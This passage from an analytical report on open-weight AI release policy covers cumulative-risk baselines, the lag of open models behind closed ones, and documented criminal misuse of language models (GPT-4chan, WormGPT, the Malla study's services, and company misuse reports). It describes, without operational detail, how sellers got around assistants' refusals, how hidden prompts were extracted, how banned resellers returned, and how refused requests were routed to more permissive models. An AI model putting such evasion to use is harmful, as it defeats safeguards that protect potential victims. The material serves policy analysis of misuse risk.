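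Whether a model passes the rule also depends on the order in which companies publish. If the company with the 7% model had kept it private, the 8% model would have added 2 points to the original 6% and failed. The other eight would have failed too, as long as nobody published something in between. A company whose model fails can wait until a rival's release makes the increase small enough to pass, then publish the same model. Waiting prevents some misuse in the meantime but doesn't limit how high the total eventually goes.

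Small steps are also very hard to detect. A trial with people would need about 9,500 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 7% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting the full rise from 6% to 16% would take about 150 per group. A trial as small as Beam's would probably find no significant difference at any of the ten steps, and would probably also miss the full rise.

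This is a practical reason to keep an old model as a second, fixed baseline. Testers would need to rerun the old model whenever they change the test, because scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable. Companies could then limit the total increase as well as the increase from each release. If the limit were 5 points above the original 6%, the sixth release, at 12%, would fail. Its developer could fairly object that misusers already have a model that gives them an 11% chance, and that the new one adds only 1 point. The developer would be giving up a product because of what five competitors had done, so few companies are likely to accept such a limit unless their rivals do too.

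Tse and colleagues propose a less strict approach. They want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative growth in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release, and to repeat the relevant tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. They don't set a limit on cumulative growth, but they recommend considering alternatives to full publication, such as giving vetted researchers access first. Their example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which security partners tested in controlled settings before wider access began. The company published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

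### The gap between open and closed models

Tse and colleagues also suggest comparing new open models with closed ones. A release that exceeds the best closed models would receive the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while one well below them would need only lighter checks.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from a few months to about a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year, using an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 tests. In June, Zhang cited an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year and noted that open models already matched or beat closed ones on some tests of reasoning and web search. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as catching up in only a few months. Saif Khan estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones, which is a good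 guide to open models in general because the best of them are Chinese.

A single figure in months doesn't show how much the gap varied between tasks. On ProtocolQA, the retrained gpt-oss was 11 points behind o3. On tacit knowledge the two were almost level, but sources differ on which was ahead. In the table, gpt-oss is 1.2 points behind, and Zhang reports the result the same way, but the text by Wallace and colleagues puts it one point ahead.

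Including closed models in the baseline lowers the estimated marginal risk of an open release, because a misuser might get help from a closed model despite its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent the most such a person could achieve. But a company that hosts a closed model can still watch for misuse and cut people off. Releasing an open model that only matches closed ones can therefore add to misuse, because it gives misusers similar abilities without that supervision.

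A model that trails the best closed models can still be dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having High capability in biology. If open models were six months to a year behind in biology, they would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026, before Beam came out. This inference is rough because the estimates of the lag come mostly from general tests. The inference is consistent with Beam's "Limited" rating, which compares Beam with the other open models available by November.

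## Which models known misusers have chosen

Tests of rival models measure what a misuser could get from each. Records of real misuse add some evidence of which models misusers choose. They presumably choose models they expect to be useful, but they can be wrong, and some early buyers of criminal chatbots paid for a tool that never arrived.

### When base models were the main option

In June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher revealed that he had run bots on /pol/, a 4chan message board known for racist and other hateful posts. The bots used GPT-4chan, which Kilcher made by further training GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters. According to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022), the training data was 134.5 million posts from the board. The Gradient, an online magazine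 about AI, reported that the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days and that users realised they were dealing with a bot because it posted so often.

GPT-4chan was a base model that Kilcher retrained on forum posts, with no helpfulness training, so it still only continued text. That was enough to write new posts, because a forum thread is a good prompt for the next post. GPT-3's success with propaganda articles suggests that propagandists can prompt a base model with existing articles in a similar way. The case of GPT-4chan is well documented, since Kilcher published the model and a video about it. But it is poor evidence of what misusers prefer, because he called the project a prank and hardly any open assistants existed at the time.

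Kilcher defended himself by asking a critic to name a likely harm that people couldn't also cause with GPT-2 or plain GPT-J. The Gradient's commentator replied that a model already tuned to produce hate speech saves work for anyone who wants to build such a bot. People downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, removed it. Several people then posted copies elsewhere, so nobody can trace how others used it.

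WormGPT, a chatbot that went on sale to criminals in mid-2023, is the best-known case in which criminals may have used a base model. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, criminals turned to GPT-J as the guardrails on assistants improved, and WormGPT's maker trained GPT-J on malicious code, phishing templates and stolen business emails. The evidence that WormGPT ran on GPT-J is thin. Its maker, Rafael Morais, told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had used GPT-J since its launch, but he declined to discuss where its models came from. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid for WormGPT for *Malla*, their study of criminal AI services, but never received access, so they couldn't check.

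Even if Morais was telling the truth, WormGPT doesn't show that a base model was good enough. When the security firm SlashNext asked it for a fraudulent business email, it wrote one that the firm found remarkably persuasive. Plain GPT-J would often fail to answer such a request, so Morais and his collaborators had probably either written a good hidden prompt or done some cheap helpfulness training of their own to make the model follow requests.

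Sales are a bad measure of how useful WormGPT was. Lin, Liao and colleagues traced 84 payments totaling $28,325 to its cryptocurrency addresses, all made in under eight weeks, but some people reported paying and getting nothing. The payments show demand for an assistant that doesn't refuse. Morais himself told Krebs on Security that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI".

### What later tools ran on

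Lin, Liao and colleagues found 14 such services for sale in 2023 and obtained samples of nine. They identified the model behind seven, using source code, network traffic and a classifier that guessed the model from its answers. For three of the services, the classifier considered six candidate models, including GPT-J, but GPT-J matched none of the three. The researchers also asked each service for malicious code and checked how often the result compiled, which is necessary but far from sufficient for the code to work.

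| Model | Kind | Services | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 | Hosted, trained to follow instructions | WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, DarkGPT | 52–65% |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Hosted assistant with refusal training | BadGPT, XXXGPT, EscapeGPT | 5–67% |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Retrained open model | FreedomGPT | 21% |

The two Davinci models were fairly close to helpful-only models. Davinci-003 is apparently the text-davinci-003 that the Alpaca team copied, and Lin, Liao and colleagues class both models as uncensored. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed customers' requests to these models without any special prompt. Their sellers therefore got the benefits of helpfulness training with few refusals, although OpenAI could still monitor their use. The wide range for GPT-3.5 presumably reflects differences in how well sellers got around its refusals.

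OpenAI retired both Davinci models in January 2024, and the three services that depended on them stopped working. Their sellers could have switched to GPT-J or the base version of Llama 2, but all three services were still unavailable in March, while FreedomGPT was running. This could mean that a base model was no substitute, or that the sellers had lost interest.

The study also covered 198 free chatbots that people had set up for similar purposes on two public platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. All but two ran on hosted assistants: 174 on GPT-3.5, 16 on Claude models and 6 on GPT-4. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, a version of Meta's Llama that its developer had retrained for role-play. These counts may overstate the preference for hosted assistants, because the builders chose from the models the platforms offered and the researchers didn't look for such projects anywhere else.

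The tools were not very effective. In a survey of 83 Americans, people recognized 78% of the phishing emails the tools had written, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The nine services also produced 22 programs that compiled and were supposed to exploit two particular software flaws, but none worked.

Two later tools sold under the WormGPT name used models other than GPT-J. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, traced one to Grok, xAI's hosted assistant, and the other to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. He got the tools to reveal their hidden instructions, one set of which mentioned Mixtral by name, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. This is reasonably good evidence of which models the tools used. The seller controlled the Mixtral tool with written instructions, so it probably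 used the instruction-tuned version rather than the base model.

### Misuse of hosted assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have caught misusing their services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and manipulative messages, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and produce daily reports on their victims. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Judging by what the scammers typed, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

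A well-prompted base model could probably have written the advertisements. It would have been less convenient for staff who needed translations all day, and its weakness with follow-up requests could have been a problem for the chatbot. OpenAI thought targeted advertising was a key reason people responded, so much of the scam's success may have had little to do with any model.

The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The posts OpenAI could find had very few views. According to other documents the user pasted into ChatGPT, teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5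 on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. R1 is an open assistant, but Qwen2.5 comes in base and tuned versions, and the user apparently didn't specify which the teams had used.

Hosted assistants contributed much more to some of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. In one, according to Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying*, hackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to around 200 of its customers in about 34 hours. Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all the work. A year earlier, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had found no evidence that its models gave hackers new capabilities. One group with apparent links to Chinese intelligence had mostly used ChatGPT to work faster and to write in other languages.

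The data theft best supports the view that post-training adds a lot to misuse, because reinforcement learning appears to help most with long, multi-step tasks. Nobody has tested whether the same hackers could have carried out the theft with a base model, but it seems unlikely that they could have left nearly all the work to one.

Novices may gain even more from helpfulness training, because they can do little with a base model. Anthropic (2025) reported that criminals with few technical skills were using AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken them years of training. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's findings, by September 2026 AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. But these are a company's judgements about users it caught, with no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than a trial.

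### Why misusers might prefer assistants

People who misuse hosted assistants put up with monitoring, refusals and bans. They could avoid all three by running a base model on their own computer, so it is tempting to infer that helpfulness training is worth a great deal to them. But a hosted assistant differs from a downloadable base model in several ways at once. Let h be the value of helpfulness training to a misuser, s the value of a larger or newer pretrained model, e the value of easy access and a familiar name, and m the cost of monitoring and refusals. Someone who chooses the hosted assistant reveals only that

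h + s + e > m.

If s and e are large enough, h could be zero.

There is some evidence that s is large. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that models a year earlier wouldn't have been as good at improving drone or missile software. People who want that kind of help have a reason to use the newest models, which are mostly hosted assistants. Hosted assistants are also easier to access. The main obstacle to using GPT-J, according to Scientific American, was affording a powerful enough computer, while anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT.

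The cost m may also be small. Many of the requests in OpenAI's 2025 report were for things like translations or code changes, which an assistant has little reason to refuse. Bans don't always keep misusers out for long either. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

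That reseller's customers used Claude first, and only the requests that Claude refused went to a competitor's model with more permissive safeguards. This order suggests that the customers or the reseller thought Claude was better and were willing to risk being refused. It doesn't show whether Claude's advantage came from pretraining or later training. Anthropic also couldn't be sure what the research was ultimately for.

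OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that got around OpenAI's block on Chinese users and used its models to produce comments and cartoons. They could have used capable Chinese open models instead, and OpenAI wrote that it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice".

### Cases that nobody sees

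Companies can report only what happens on their own services. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which its own safeguards and investigators had found. Anthropic has suggested that its cases probably reflect wider patterns, but it can't check this for models that people run themselves. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models, and that gpt-oss-120b alone had over 3 million downloads a month.

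A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose 500 misusers use hosted assistants, 400 use open assistants and 100 use base models. If investigators notice 20% of the first group and 1% of the other two, they record 100, 4 and 1 cases. Hosted assistants then make up 95% of the recorded cases but only half of all cases.

OpenAI could see that Chinese law enforcement used DeepSeek and Qwen only because the user pasted their reports into ChatGPT. In June 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that misusers would start running models locally, where companies could no longer see them (*Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier on Security). The 2026 reports show that many misusers still used hosted assistants, but nobody knows how many had stopped using them.

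Records that don't come from a hosting company can show very different choices. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that hosted services aren't every misuser's first choice, but it isn't evidence about helpfulness training, because image models aren't assistants.

Comparing open assistants with base models avoids much of the bias, because people can run both privately and investigators are about equally unlikely to notice either. The few known cases since 2023 more often involve models with further training: FreedomGPT's retrained Llama 2, Pygmalion-13B, Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model behind Pygmalion had no refusal training to remove, so the retraining mainly made it better at playing a part in conversation. This is weak evidence that training a base model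 to converse makes it more attractive to misusers.

However, most of these cases involve people who offered a chatbot to others, and a chatbot has to work for customers who can't write a clever prompt. A skilled person who prompts a base model at home has no product to advertise and would probably never appear in any record.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful data would come from base models and tuned versions of the same size that were published together, as they often are. If police recorded which version they found on seized computers, a strong preference for tuned versions couldn't be due to better pretraining or differences in monitoring. It could still be partly due to familiarity, since most people who download a model have heard only of the tuned version.

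Knowing where people go after a ban or a refusal would also help. If they move to an older open assistant when a newer and larger base model is available, they probably value the later training more than the better pretraining. Companies would have to pool their records to find this out, as they already do occasionally. For example, OpenAI learned from one of Anthropic's reports that an influence operation on Claude was linked to a group OpenAI had banned the year before.

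A company could estimate h more directly from its own logs. It could write harmless equivalents of banned users' requests and give them to the assistant and to its base model, using a good prompt for the base model. If the base model handled most of them about as well, convenience would more likely be the reason those users chose the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few organizations that could do this for the leading models, because they have the logs and the private base models.

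Investigators could in principle also identify models, including downloaded ones, from the text of real attacks, but this has produced little so far. Lin, Liao and colleagues compared the criminal services' output with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and found none similar enough to suggest that one of the services had generated it. Their classifier told six quite different models apart with a precision of 87%. Telling a base model from its tuned version would probably be harder, especially if the user had prompted the base model well.
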